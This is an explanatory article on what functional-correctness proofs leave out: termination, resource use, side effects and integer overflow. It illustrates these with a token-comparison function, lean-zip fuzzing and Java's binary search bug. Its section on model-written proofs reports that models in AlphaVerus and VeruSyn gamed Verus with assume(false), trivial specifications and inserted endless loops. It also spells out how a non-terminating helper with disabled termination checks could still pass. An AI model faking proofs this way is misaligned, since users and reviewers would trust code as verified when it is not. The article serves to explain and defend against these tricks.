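# What functional correctness specifications leave out: termination, resources, side effects and information flow

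## What does a proof of functional correctness prove?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The most common kind of specification is for functional correctness and states, in a formal language, which results the program may return for which inputs. A verifier is a tool that accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification for all permitted inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Well-known verifiers include Dafny, Verus (for programs written in Rust) and Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

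The method is old but has never had many users, mostly because it takes so much labor. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) repeats the classic figure that the engineers behind seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. Language models are reducing that labor. The post, written by a self-described beginner, reports that several models could prove a demanding theorem about a piece of decompression code in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Models also write a great deal of code that nobody proves anything about. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, pointed to a 100,000-line C compiler that boots Linux but that nobody had proved correct. Anthropic built it with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000.

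If proofs become easy to produce, far more software will be labelled "verified", but the label is only as useful as the statement that was proved.

### Contracts and Hoare triples

That statement usually takes the form of a contract. Its precondition is what must hold when the program starts, and its postcondition is what must hold when the program finishes. Take a function Check(secret, guess), which compares a stored 16-byte secret, say an access token, with a 16-byte guess, and returns true exactly when the two are equal. Its contract is short:

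```
Check(secret, guess) returns result
  requires  length(secret) = 16 and length(guess) = 16
  ensures   result = true if and only if
            secret[k] = guess[k] for every k from 0 to 15
```

An ordinary implementation walks through the arrays and stops at the first difference:

```
i := 0
while i < 16:
    if secret[i] ≠ guess[i]: return false
    i := i + 1
return true
```

In 1969, Tony Hoare published a logic for proving that a program meets its specification. Its basic unit, the Hoare triple, is usually written {P} C {Q} and means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. This is called partial correctness because it covers only runs that finish. Total correctness also requires that C finish, which takes a separate argument.

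Each construct of the language has a rule. For an assignment, the condition required beforehand is the one wanted afterwards, with the variable replaced by the expression assigned to it. If x = 5 is to hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 = 5 must hold before it, so {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a valid triple. Two commands in a row require a middle condition that the first command guarantees and the second can start from. A conditional requires a proof for each branch.

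Loops are harder because the number of times the body will run is generally unknown. The standard technique is to use a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. For Check, the invariant is that i lies between 0 and 16 and secret[k] = guess[k] for every k below i. The rest of the proof consists of four short arguments.

1. At the start i is 0. There are no positions below 0, so the invariant holds trivially.
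2. Suppose the invariant holds, i is below 16 and the bytes at position i match. Then the bytes match at every position below i + 1, so the invariant still holds after i goes up by one.
3. If the loop runs to its end, i is at least 16 and, by the invariant, at most 16. All sixteen bytes match, and true is the right answer.
4. If the function returns early, it has found a position below 16 where the bytes differ, and false is the right answer.

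A verifier does the same thing mechanically. It turns the code, the contract and the invariants into a list of logical formulas, called verification conditions, and accepts the program once it has a proof of each. It also checks properties the programmer never wrote down, such as that secret[i] stays inside the array. Dafny and Verus pass the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for a proof or a counterexample. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof steps, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Most of the effort goes into the invariants and proof steps. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write both code and proof from formal specifications, and found that the models produced implementations easily but struggled with the proofs.

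Once a proof exists, a user of the program has to read the theorem but can mostly ignore the proof itself. The theorem in ImperialViolet is about a function that builds a decoding table for Zstandard, a compression format. It guarantees that whenever the function returns a table, the table has the right size, each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for, and every step of the decoder lands on a valid state. In that table, for each symbol that can occur and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that target. An optimized decoder relies on all of these properties, which in most languages would be written in a comment. The theorem doesn't cover speed, and the decoder built around the table runs ten times slower than the standard zstd tool.

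### Traces and refinement

A trace is the sequence of states or events in one execution of a program. If the first byte of the guess is wrong, Check returns false when i is 0. If only the last byte is wrong, i goes from 0 to 15 before Check returns false. The contract relates only the inputs to the result, so it accepts both traces without distinguishing them.

A contract can cover more of the trace if somebody writes it that way. Slides that the developers of Lean presented in June 2026 include a miniature programming language that Andres Erbsen of Google devised to test proof speed. Its postconditions can refer to the list of input and output events so far, the memory, and the program's variables. The sample contract requires that the final memory match the initial memory, that the only event be the reading of some value v, and that the variable a hold v at the end. A program that also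 printed v would violate this contract but satisfy one that mentioned only a.

Refinement is the general form of the idea. An implementation refines a specification when every behavior of the implementation is one that the specification allows:

behaviors(implementation) ⊆ behaviors(specification)

A proof of functional correctness establishes refinement in a narrow sense, for inputs and results only. If a behavior of Check is a pair of inputs together with a result, all terminating versions that satisfy the contract have identical behaviors, because the contract permits exactly one result for each pair of inputs. The contract therefore provides no basis for preferring one version over another. The same versions differ widely if a behavior is the whole trace, including memory contents, messages sent and time elapsed.

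### Four ways verified code goes wrong

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) sorts the failures into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. Wrong properties can be divided further, since a contract may describe results badly or describe them perfectly but omit everything else.

| What fails | How it could happen to Check |
|---|---|
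| The proof is invalid | The proof contains a placeholder that the tool accepts without checking |
| The postcondition is too weak | The contract requires only that the arrays be equal if the result is true, so a version that always returns false passes |
| The contract omits a whole kind of behavior | The function returns the right answer and also writes the secret to a log file |
| The trusted base fails | The compiler produces wrong machine code for the comparison |

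**Invalid proofs.** Most verifiers have a command that accepts a step without proof, so that people can fill in the details later. In Lean the command is `sorry`, and a careless setup can accept a proof that contains it. Bursuc and colleagues screened their models' output for such shortcuts. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a more unusual case, which came to light in September 2026. The logical definition of a string-slicing function in Lean disagreed with its compiled code. For a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position, the definition gave the empty string and the compiled code gave the whole string. Lean's `native_decide` feature lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, so the two results could be combined to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's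 Last Theorem.

The kernel was sound, and a standard command that lists a proof's axioms exposed the extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem within hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. Computer Things describes bugs in theorem provers as much rarer than every other cause of trouble, which seems right for people who run the recommended checks.

**Weak postconditions.** The benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 formal specifications, and one of them, which came from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER, asks for a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. The postcondition has two parts. The result must be in ascending order, and for every number x:

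x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result)

A model met this specification with a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. The empty list is sorted. It also has no elements, so for every x, "x is in the list" and "x occurs exactly once" are both false, and the two sides agree.

The words "exactly once" are in the wrong place. They should be a requirement on the elements of the result, separate from the requirement that the result contain the same numbers as the input. As written, the postcondition accepts any ascending list without repeats whose members all come from the input. The input in the task's example has six distinct numbers, so 64 lists pass, one for each subset, and only one of them is the list the task's author wanted. Running that example once would have exposed the empty list.

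How common is this? Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The sample is small and comes from benchmark problems, many of which models had translated from other languages, so the rate may not carry over to specifications that engineers write for production. It does concern the successes, the cases that a score would count as verified code. (Training a model against such a score raises the stakes, since it rewards whatever gets past the verifier.)

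ImperialViolet's table theorem has a milder form of the weakness. It begins "whenever the function returns a table", so a function that never returned one would satisfy it. Three unit tests from the Zstandard standard rule out such a function. The tests complement the proof because each requires one exact answer, which a universal theorem may not do.

Check's contract fixes a single result for every permitted input, so saying more about results could not make it stronger. It still allows versions that nobody would want to run. A version might return the right answer only after a year, or after filling the machine's memory. It might overwrite the caller's data, send the secret to a server, or reveal the secret through its running time. It might also break when two threads use the same arrays at once. Partial correctness also allows a version that never returns.

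An author can fix a weak postcondition using the vocabulary it already has, as with the misplaced "exactly once". Specifying omitted behavior requires new vocabulary: a count of steps, a measure of memory, a list of events, or a comparison between two executions. Careful reading of the contract is therefore a poor way to catch these omissions, because what the contract states about results is true and complete.

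A proof relies on a trusted base, which is the compiler, runtime, hardware and assumptions that it does not check. The same program also contains unverified code, which has no proof at all. Karthikeyan Bhargavan has worked for years on HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. His *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) covers the library's record over nine years. HACL\* consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly that tools generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C glue. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the glue, for example in the handling of byte order on unusual platforms.

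A little over one percent of the code produced most of the reported bugs, though this comes from a developer's account of his own project, and he gives no count for the glue.

### lean-zip

By early 2026, AI agents had converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean and proved theorems about the result, called lean-zip. The main theorem is that if you compress an array of bytes smaller than one gibibyte (1024³ bytes) at any compression level and then decompress the output, the decompressor reports success and returns the original bytes.

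The theorem covers every such array, which no amount of testing could do. But it applies only to compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it guarantees nothing about files from elsewhere, which are most of what a decompressor handles. Taken alone, it does not even require compression, since a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Nobody suspects lean-zip of this, because other proofs in it deal with the compressed format and the code passed a test suite. A later form of the theorem, in the June slides from Lean, gives the decompressor a maximum output size and guarantees success when the original data fit within it. This version also does not cover files from elsewhere.

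*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs to look for crashes. The author removed all theorems, specifications and documentation from the code so that the AI agent running the tests, a Claude model, would not learn that the code had been verified and give up early. The author also removed the optional links to the original C library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours against six entry points, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It used tools that detect memory errors and undefined behavior at run time, and wrote 48 attack files by hand based on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 executions, it found four inputs that caused crashes.

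The tools found no memory errors in the code that Lean had compiled from lean-zip. The round-trip theorem contributed little to this good result, since it has no clause about memory safety. The agent itself credited Lean's type system. The run also did not test the theorem much, because tools of this kind look for crashes and memory errors and could miss output that is well-formed but wrong.

The first bug was in the parser that reads ZIP archives. The parser passed the compressed size recorded for each entry to a read operation without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file that records a size of several exabytes therefore makes the program request more memory than any machine has, and the process dies. The ordinary unzip tool checks the recorded size first. The post at one point describes the fuzzed code as consisting only of verified code, but its author later notes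 that the archive parser had no theorems, even in the original repository.

A proof about the parser's results might not have prevented the crash. Suppose somebody had proved that the parser returns an error for every malformed archive. If the logic assumes that every request for memory succeeds, that proof can be valid even though the real process can run out of memory before it returns anything. To rule out the crash, the specification would also need a clause about memory.

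The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes, 24 of them for a header. On a 64-bit system this sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the result is 23. The runtime set aside 23 bytes, then read file contents into them as if there were room for n, overwriting whatever lay next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with its size field set to the maximum triggered the bug, as did a five-line Lean program that had nothing to do with compression. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), version 4.29.1 of 14 April fixed it with checked arithmetic, and the same read now produces an out-of-memory error.

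One can object that none of this counts against the proofs, because nobody refuted a proved statement. The round-trip theorem still holds, nothing had been proved about the parser, and the overflow was in C++ code outside the reach of any proof about lean-zip. The post itself acknowledges that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover, which makes its title a bit unfair.

The objection is entirely right as a defense of the theorem, but it does much less to defend the program. Someone who opens a ZIP file runs the parser, the decompressor and the runtime together, and the 156-byte file did its damage regardless of what the theorem guaranteed about the decompressor. The confusion arises because Lean had checked theorems about particular functions, while the title makes a claim about "this program". Lean's own developers were no more careful. Their June slides, from two months after the bugs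 came to light, introduce the round-trip theorem with the words "proved the code correct".

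## Will the program ever finish?

A Hoare triple covers only runs that finish, so a function can meet its contract and still hang. Here is a version of Check that is slightly shorter than the ordinary one:

```
i := 0
while i < 16:
    if secret[i] = guess[i]: i := i + 1
return true
```

When the bytes at position i match, the loop adds one to i. When they differ, nothing changes, so the loop compares the same two bytes forever. The program therefore returns true for a correct guess and never returns for a wrong one.

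This version meets Check's contract under partial correctness, and the invariant from the ordinary version proves it. The loop exits only when i reaches 16, and by then all the bytes match, so true is the right answer. The contract also requires false for unequal arrays, but this version never returns on unequal arrays, so it never returns a wrong result.

A single unit test with a wrong guess would hang and expose the bug. If nobody ran that test before putting the function into a login service, every mistyped token would tie up a thread until somebody killed the process.

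### Partial and total correctness

*Partial Incorrectness Logic* (Verscht, Wáng and Kaminski, 2025) defines the two kinds of correctness with a pair of functions that go back to Edsger Dijkstra. Each takes a command C and a postcondition Q and gives a set of starting states.

- The weakest precondition, wp(C, Q), contains every state from which C finishes in a state that satisfies Q.
- The weakest liberal precondition, wlp(C, Q), contains every state from which C either finishes in a state that satisfies Q or never finishes.

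"Weakest" means that the set is as large as possible. A precondition P is good enough if every state that satisfies it lies in the set:

{P} C {Q} holds for partial correctness ⇔ P ⊆ wlp(C, Q)

{P} C {Q} holds for total correctness ⇔ P ⊆ wp(C, Q)

Every final state satisfies the postcondition "true", so wp(C, true) contains exactly the states from which C finishes. That gives the relation between the two:

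wp(C, Q) = wlp(C, Q) ∩ wp(C, true)

Total correctness is partial correctness plus termination. For a fixed secret, all 2¹²⁸ possible guesses lie in the weakest liberal precondition of the looping version of Check, but only one lies in its weakest precondition.

### Why an endless loop satisfies every postcondition

Let Q be any postcondition, even "0 = 1", for the loop `while true: skip`, where `skip` does nothing. Hoare's rule for loops requires an invariant that the body preserves whenever the guard (the loop's condition) is true. The rule then guarantees that after the loop the invariant holds and the guard is false.

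1. Choose "true" as the invariant. The body preserves it, since nothing could make it fail.
2. By the rule, the guard is false after the loop. But the guard is the constant "true", so this is a contradiction.
3. A contradiction implies every statement, and therefore implies Q.
4. Any code after the loop starts from the same contradiction, so every later claim follows as well, including the claim that the return value is right.

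There is nothing wrong with the rule. The triple describes the states in which the loop ends, and there are none.

The same loop, `while true: skip`, shows how wp and wlp differ. For any loop, let X be the set of good starting states. A state belongs to X if the guard is false and Q already holds, or if the guard is true and one pass through the body leads back into X. In `while true: skip`, the guard is always true and the body leaves the state unchanged, so the condition reduces to X = X, which every set of states satisfies. The weakest liberal precondition is defined as the largest solution, here the set of all states, and the weakest precondition as the smallest, here the empty set.

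Verscht and colleagues trace the difference in difficulty to the same source. To show that a set lies inside the largest solution, it is enough to check that the set is an invariant, meaning that one pass of the loop preserves it. No equally simple rule exists for the smallest solution, so total correctness needs an extra argument.

In many verifiers, the `assume` command accepts a statement without proof. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that `assume(false)` has much the same effect as a loop that never ends. In both cases no run reaches the next line, so any claim about that line is true.

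### Termination measures

Proving termination takes an extra argument, in which the programmer names a measure, a value that gets smaller on every pass and cannot get smaller forever. Diffblue's documentation for a C verifier credits this argument to Robert Floyd's 1967 paper *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, published two years before Hoare's. Dafny's *Termination* describes the usual notation, a `decreases` clause on the loop or recursive function.

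Kani, a verifier for Rust from Amazon Web Services, uses a typical form of the proof obligation. For a loop with guard G, body B, invariant I and measure d, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, give it as:

{I ∧ G ∧ d = d₀ ∧ d₀ ≥ 0} B {0 ≤ d < d₀}

Here d₀ is the measure's value when the pass begins. The ordinary version of Check has the measure 16 − i, which falls by one on each pass that doesn't return. The looping version leaves 16 − i unchanged on a mismatch, so the verifier rejects it. No other measure would work either, because a mismatch changes no variable, so every expression keeps its value.

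Delmas and colleagues' own example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor behind AWS Lambda, uses to limit input and output rates. The loop replaces the pair (a, b) by (b, a mod b) until b is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are:

(48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0)

The measure is b, which goes 18, 12, 6, 0. It always falls, because a remainder is smaller than the number one divides by.

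Kani can also prove that a loop ends without any measure, by writing out enough copies of the body to cover the longest possible run. For 64-bit inputs the longest run is 93 passes. That proof had not finished after an hour, whereas the one with an invariant and a measure took 0.54 seconds. (The comparison is a little unfair. The fast proof had the easier postcondition that the result is positive, and the slow one aimed to show that the result divides both inputs.)

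The measure can take values in any well-founded order, which is an order without infinite descending chains, and the values need not be numbers. The natural numbers qualify, but the integers do not, because they contain the infinite descending chain 0, −1, −2 and so on. The positive fractions do not qualify either, because one can keep halving them.

Pairs of natural numbers are useful when no single number falls every time. The standard example is the Ackermann function:

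```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)              if m > 0
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))    if m > 0 and n > 0
```

Neither m nor n decreases in every recursive call. Verus' *Lexicographic decreases clauses* therefore uses the pair (m, n) and compares pairs in dictionary order, first by m and then by n if the m values are equal. *Proofs of termination*, from the manual for F\*, another verification language, goes through the three calls one at a time. In A(m − 1, 1), m decreases. In A(m, n − 1), m stays the same and n decreases. In the outer call on the last line, m decreases again, so the second argument can be any size.

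That second argument can get much bigger. Computing A(2, 3) means first finding A(2, 2), which is 7, and then calling A(1, 7), so n jumps from 3 to 7. The recursion still has to end, because the first argument can fall only finitely many times, and while it stays the same the second argument can only fall.

One can often prove partial correctness first and leave termination for later, but John McCarthy's "91 function" is a counterexample. It returns n − 10 if n is above 100, and otherwise calls itself on its own result for n + 11. A suitable measure for proving termination is 101 − n, or 0 if that is negative. To show that the measure falls at the outer call, one has to show that the inner call returned something larger than n, which is a fact about the function's results. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) point out in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that the prover has to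 establish the inner call's postcondition and the falling measure together.

### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. How can Dafny prove termination, then?

Dafny checks a measure that somebody supplied or that it guessed. It doesn't decide for every program whether it finishes, and it may reject programs that do. For example, one loop halves a number n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. The loop has stopped for every starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always does (this is the Collatz conjecture). A verifier will reject the loop until someone finds a measure. Verifiers reject some programs that finish, which is a nuisance, because accepting one that doesn't would make the proof worthless.

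This division of labor suits language models well, because a wrong guess costs only another attempt. They do guess wrong. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) includes a loop over two variables, i and j. If i is smaller, the loop swaps them. If i is larger, it sets j equal to i. If they are equal, it lowers i by one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, assumed that i keeps falling. In fact the loop can go round in a circle:

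(4, 5) → (5, 4) → (5, 5) → (4, 5)

If the model had given i as a measure, a verifier would have rejected it because i rises from 4 to 5 on the first step.

### Fuel

Functions used in specifications and proofs must terminate, because a non-terminating definition can make the logic inconsistent. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the example of a function defined as bogus(i) = bogus(i) + 1. If Verus accepted this definition, bogus(3) would equal bogus(3) + 1, so 0 would equal 1, and any statement could be proved, even a false one.

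But some functions that people want to reason about can run forever. An interpreter, for example, runs forever whenever the program it interprets does. The usual solution is fuel, an extra number that counts down and stops the function at zero. Nezamabadi and colleagues define the meaning of Dafny programs this way. Their interpreter uses one unit of fuel each time it enters a method or reaches the top of a loop. When no fuel remains, it returns a timeout error, which is distinct from every ordinary result.

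Fuel makes any function terminate, but may not make it more useful. With fuel, the looping version of Check always returns, but for a wrong guess it returns a timeout, however much fuel it had. A theorem that begins "whenever the result is not a timeout" expresses only partial correctness, and a function that times out immediately would satisfy it. Total correctness also requires a proof that for every permitted input some amount of fuel produces a real answer. For the ordinary version of Check, 17 ticks are enough, one for each time execution can reach the top of the loop.

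Returning an ordinary value when the fuel runs out is worse. If Check has only 10 ticks and returns false when they run out, it rejects the correct token, and the caller can't tell this from a real mismatch. A verifier can catch the error using Check's contract, but not using a weaker contract that only requires the arrays to be equal whenever the result is true.

Another safeguard is to prove that extra fuel never changes an answer. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) needed lemmas showing this because its recursion ran with more fuel than necessary, and the result must not depend on the excess. Such a proof would fail for the faulty Check, which returns false for the correct token with 10 ticks and true with 17.

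### Endless loops in model-written proofs

An endless loop is usually a programmer's mistake, but it can be a shortcut for a model whose goal is to get code accepted by a verifier. Two projects that used Verus encountered this.

The earlier one, *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), used Llama 3.1 70B, a model that is now far out of date, to translate Dafny programs into Verus. Translations that passed the verifier and a set of filters went into a pool of examples, and the model was given samples from that pool in the next round. Its weights never changed, so anything it learned came from the examples.

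To find out what the filters contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and continued the process on 100 programs. The success rate looked excellent, but mainly because the model was using `assume(false)`. The statement appeared in one program at first and soon in all of them, since each success became an example to copy. When the researchers blocked it, the model turned to trivial specifications and rarely used debugging commands, such as one that permits infinite loops. The paper gives examples of these later tricks but doesn't count them, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

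The move from `assume(false)` to infinite loops was a small step, because both make the rest of the function unreachable. Blocking one by name leaves the other available.

One of the AlphaVerus filters also depends on termination. It has a model try to satisfy each new specification with a trivial solution, such as returning an empty array, and discards the specification if that works. If endless loops counted as solutions, the filter would discard every specification, even the good ones.

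*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes the second project, VeruSyn, which produces training data. Models wrote Rust programs with specifications and proofs, and the project kept 6.9 million that Verus accepted. The paper reports that fine-tuned models, especially small ones, were prone to cheat. Most often they changed the specification, but they also added assumptions and, in some cases, an endless loop.

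The published example of an endless loop is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns, for each position, the largest number so far. The model's code computes this list correctly. What's missing is the loop invariant that would let Verus confirm it. Instead, just before the line that returns the list, the model put

```
loop { assert(true); }
```

and Verus accepted the function. So the model had a correct program and made it useless in order to avoid proving that it was correct. Comparing the specification before and after would not have caught this, because the model had left the specification alone.

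According to the paper, training on such output without a filter makes a model cheat more and more. This is the same escalation as in AlphaVerus, except that here the model's weights would encode the cheating.

The paper describes Verus's response, a fall 2025 release that requires loops to have a `decreases` clause. The VeruSyn team updated its data by having a model add the missing measures and checking the programs with the new version of Verus. The collection shrank from 7.7 million to 6.9 million programs. A program could fail because of the new requirement or because the release also reorganized some of Verus's built-in names, so the drop doesn't show how many programs had endless loops.

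The new rule would stop both the published example and the looping version of Check. But Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* calls this check "a lint, not a complete guarantee of termination", a lint being a tool that flags likely mistakes. The check covers one function at a time and assumes that every function called within it will finish. A programmer can also switch the check off with the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`.

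Together, the two gaps make the old trick possible again. A programmer can write a helper function that loops forever, disable termination checking for it, and give it the postcondition "false", which it satisfies because it never returns. Check can then call the helper and return any value. The proof succeeds because Check contains no loop and Verus assumes that the helper finishes. Anyone who filters model-written proofs should therefore search for the attribute that disables termination checking as well as for `assume`. The attribute is easy to find because it has to appear in the source code.

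### Long waits and servers

Even a program with a valid proof of termination may take too long to be useful. If we put a loop in front of Check that counts down from 2¹²⁸ to zero, a verifier will accept it at once, because the counter serves as the termination measure. At a billion passes per second, the loop would take about 10²² years. The Ackermann function has the same problem, though nobody designed it to be slow. A(4, 2) is a number with 19,729 digits. Ruling out such waits requires a bound on the number of steps, which is a separate and usually harder proof.

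A server, by contrast, should never finish. Its main loop reads a request, answers it and goes back for the next one, so the loop has no measure, and the developer can legitimately use the attribute that turns off the termination check. A postcondition on the loop would be worthless, because an endless loop satisfies every postcondition. The developer can instead prove that the code for each request terminates, and state as a property of the server's trace that every request eventually gets a reply. Properties of this kind, called liveness properties, are much harder to prove when several threads share the work.

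## Do the program's numbers behave like the specification's numbers?

In mathematics an integer can be any size, but a processor works on integers of a fixed width, usually 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. An unsigned n-bit integer ranges from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and a signed one from −2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. An `int` in Java, and in C on most machines, is a signed 32-bit integer, so its maximum is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

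An operation overflows when its true result doesn't fit in the n bits available. Java then keeps the lowest n bits, which amounts to adding or subtracting a multiple of 2ⁿ. This is called wraparound. With 8 unsigned bits, 200 + 100 gives 300 − 256 = 44. C also wraps unsigned integers but leaves signed overflow undefined, which means the language standard allows the program to do anything. A C compiler may therefore assume that signed overflow never happens. If a programmer tests for signed overflow with x + 1 < x, the compiler may delete the test, because no mathematical integer satisfies that condition.

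Contracts usually refer to mathematical integers. If the verifier treats the program's variables as mathematical integers too, the proof may not apply to the program that actually runs.

### Check with an 8-bit sum

The XOR of two bytes is 0 if they are equal and a number from 1 to 255 if they differ. This version of Check adds up the XORs:

```
sum := 0
i := 0
while i < 16:
    sum := sum + (secret[i] XOR guess[i])
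    i := i + 1
return (sum = 0)
```

The program meets its contract over the mathematical integers. The loop invariant is that `sum` equals the total of the XORs at all positions below `i`. No XOR is negative, so the total can be 0 only if every XOR is 0, which means all sixteen pairs match.

Now suppose `sum` is an unsigned 8-bit variable, a natural choice in code that handles bytes. If the secret begins with the bytes 0 and 0, the guess begins with 128 and 128, and the other fourteen bytes match, the two differences add up to 256. This wraps to 0, so the function returns true for two different arrays.

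This makes a login service easy to break into. If an attacker fixes any fifteen bytes of the guess and tries all 256 values of the remaining one, its XOR with the secret byte also takes all 256 values, and exactly one of them makes the total a multiple of 256. The function therefore accepts 2¹²⁰ guesses instead of one, and an attacker needs at most 256 attempts.

Tests could easily miss this bug. If a guess differs from the secret in only one byte, the sum lies between 1 and 255 and the function correctly returns false. A random wrong guess has about a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the bug.

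The contract describes the right result, and a verifier that models 8-bit addition would reject this program. The proof fails to rule out the error only when its arithmetic differs from the machine's.

### The binary search bug

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. Java's standard library kept two indexes, `low` and `high`, for the part still under search, and computed the middle as

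```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Jon Bentley had proved a program with the same line correct in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*. A proof of this kind uses the invariant that if the value is in the array, it lies between `low` and `high`. The average of two indexes lies between them, so the program reads a valid element. It then either finds the value or moves one of the indexes past the middle, so the range shrinks on every pass and the search ends.

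The author of the Java version, Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that both programs contained the same bug. In Java it had gone unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. The false step is the one about the average. Take an array of 1.5 billion elements and a value in the upper half:

1. At the start `low` is 0 and `high` is 1,499,999,999, so `mid` is 749,999,999.
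2. The value is larger than that element, so `low` becomes 750,000,000.
3. Now `low` + `high` is 2,249,999,999, which is above the maximum and wraps to −2,044,967,297.
4. Half of that is −1,022,483,648, which is not a valid index.

Java stops with an exception at this point. A C program may read whatever happens to be at that address.

Bloch puts the threshold at 2³⁰ elements, roughly a billion. Strictly, it is one element higher. The last index in an array of 2³⁰ elements is 2³⁰ − 1, and twice that is 2³¹ − 2, which just fits. (An off-by-one error seems forgivable in a post about how hard binary search is to get right.)

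The usual repair is

```
mid = low + (high - low) / 2
```

Over the mathematical integers this equals the old formula. But no intermediate value now exceeds `high`, so nothing overflows, and the example correctly gives 1,124,999,999.

For C, Bloch suggested adding the two indices and converting the sum to an unsigned integer before halving it, a line quoted in *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006). The conversion comes too late if the signed addition overflows, because C doesn't define the result. The published fix had this bug for twenty months. In February 2008, after an engineer at Nokia pointed it out, Bloch corrected the line to convert each index before adding.

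Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct. This is good advice, but the case doesn't support it very well. Bentley had tested the program as well as proving it, and the tests missed the bug because a billion-element array was inconceivable in the 1980s. A proof that used 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the line that computes the midpoint, regardless of the size of arrays in use at the time.

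People also argued about whether the algorithm or the integer type was at fault, as *a survey of binary search* recounts. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed languages that give programmers machine arithmetic. A fix can change either the code or the integer type, and the choice affects what has to be proved.

### Three remedies

| Remedy | Added to the contract | Added to the proof | Cost when the program runs |
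|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that nothing overflows | Sometimes a limit on the inputs | For each operation, an argument that its result fits | None |
| Specify wraparound exactly | Remainders modulo 2ⁿ wherever a result may wrap | Reasoning about remainders or individual bits | None |
| Use arbitrary-precision integers | Nothing | Nothing | More time and memory |

To prove that nothing overflows, the verifier adds a proof obligation for every arithmetic operation. For the original midpoint line, the obligation is low + high ≤ 2³¹ − 1. The invariant implies only that both indexes lie inside the array, so the proof fails until the programmer changes the formula or adds the precondition that the array has at most 2³⁰ elements. Every caller must satisfy that precondition, whereas changing the formula adds no requirement for callers.

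For Check with an 8-bit sum, the obligation is false, and no annotation will help. With a 16-bit sum it is true, but to prove it the programmer has to strengthen the invariant with sum ≤ 255 × i, leaving the contract unchanged. After sixteen additions the total is at most 255 × 16 = 4080, below the 16-bit maximum of 65,535.

Annotations can overflow too. The verifier Kani takes its invariants as Rust expressions, and the one that Delmas and colleagues wrote for the greatest common divisor covers every candidate divisor from 1 up to, but not including, a + 1. If a is the largest 64-bit number, a + 1 doesn't fit, so they used saturating addition, which stops at the maximum instead of wrapping. For that value of a, the range leaves out a itself, though this didn't matter for the modest postcondition they were proving.

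A wider type avoids the difficulty. A contract for Hifitime, a time-management library used in aerospace, converts centuries and nanoseconds to 128-bit integers before combining them. Checking the code against that contract exposed a sign error.

A program free of overflow can still compute the wrong result. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language made for verification. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, but for the post-quantum encryption schemes and the network protocols these established only the absence of overflow and other run-time errors. The agents' code for one scheme, FrodoKEM, always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is right only for the smallest version. The prover still discharged every obligation, and published test vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

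**Specifying wraparound.** Some programs need wraparound. The hash function SHA-256, for instance, adds numbers modulo 2³² by design. The contract for such an addition states that the result is (a + b) mod 2³², and overflow is then ordinary behavior. Applied to the 8-bit Check, this changes the invariant to

sum = (total of the XORs below i) mod 256

The invariant holds, but the last step of the proof now fails because a total of 256 also leaves remainder 0. So the verifier finds the bug here too, though in a different place.

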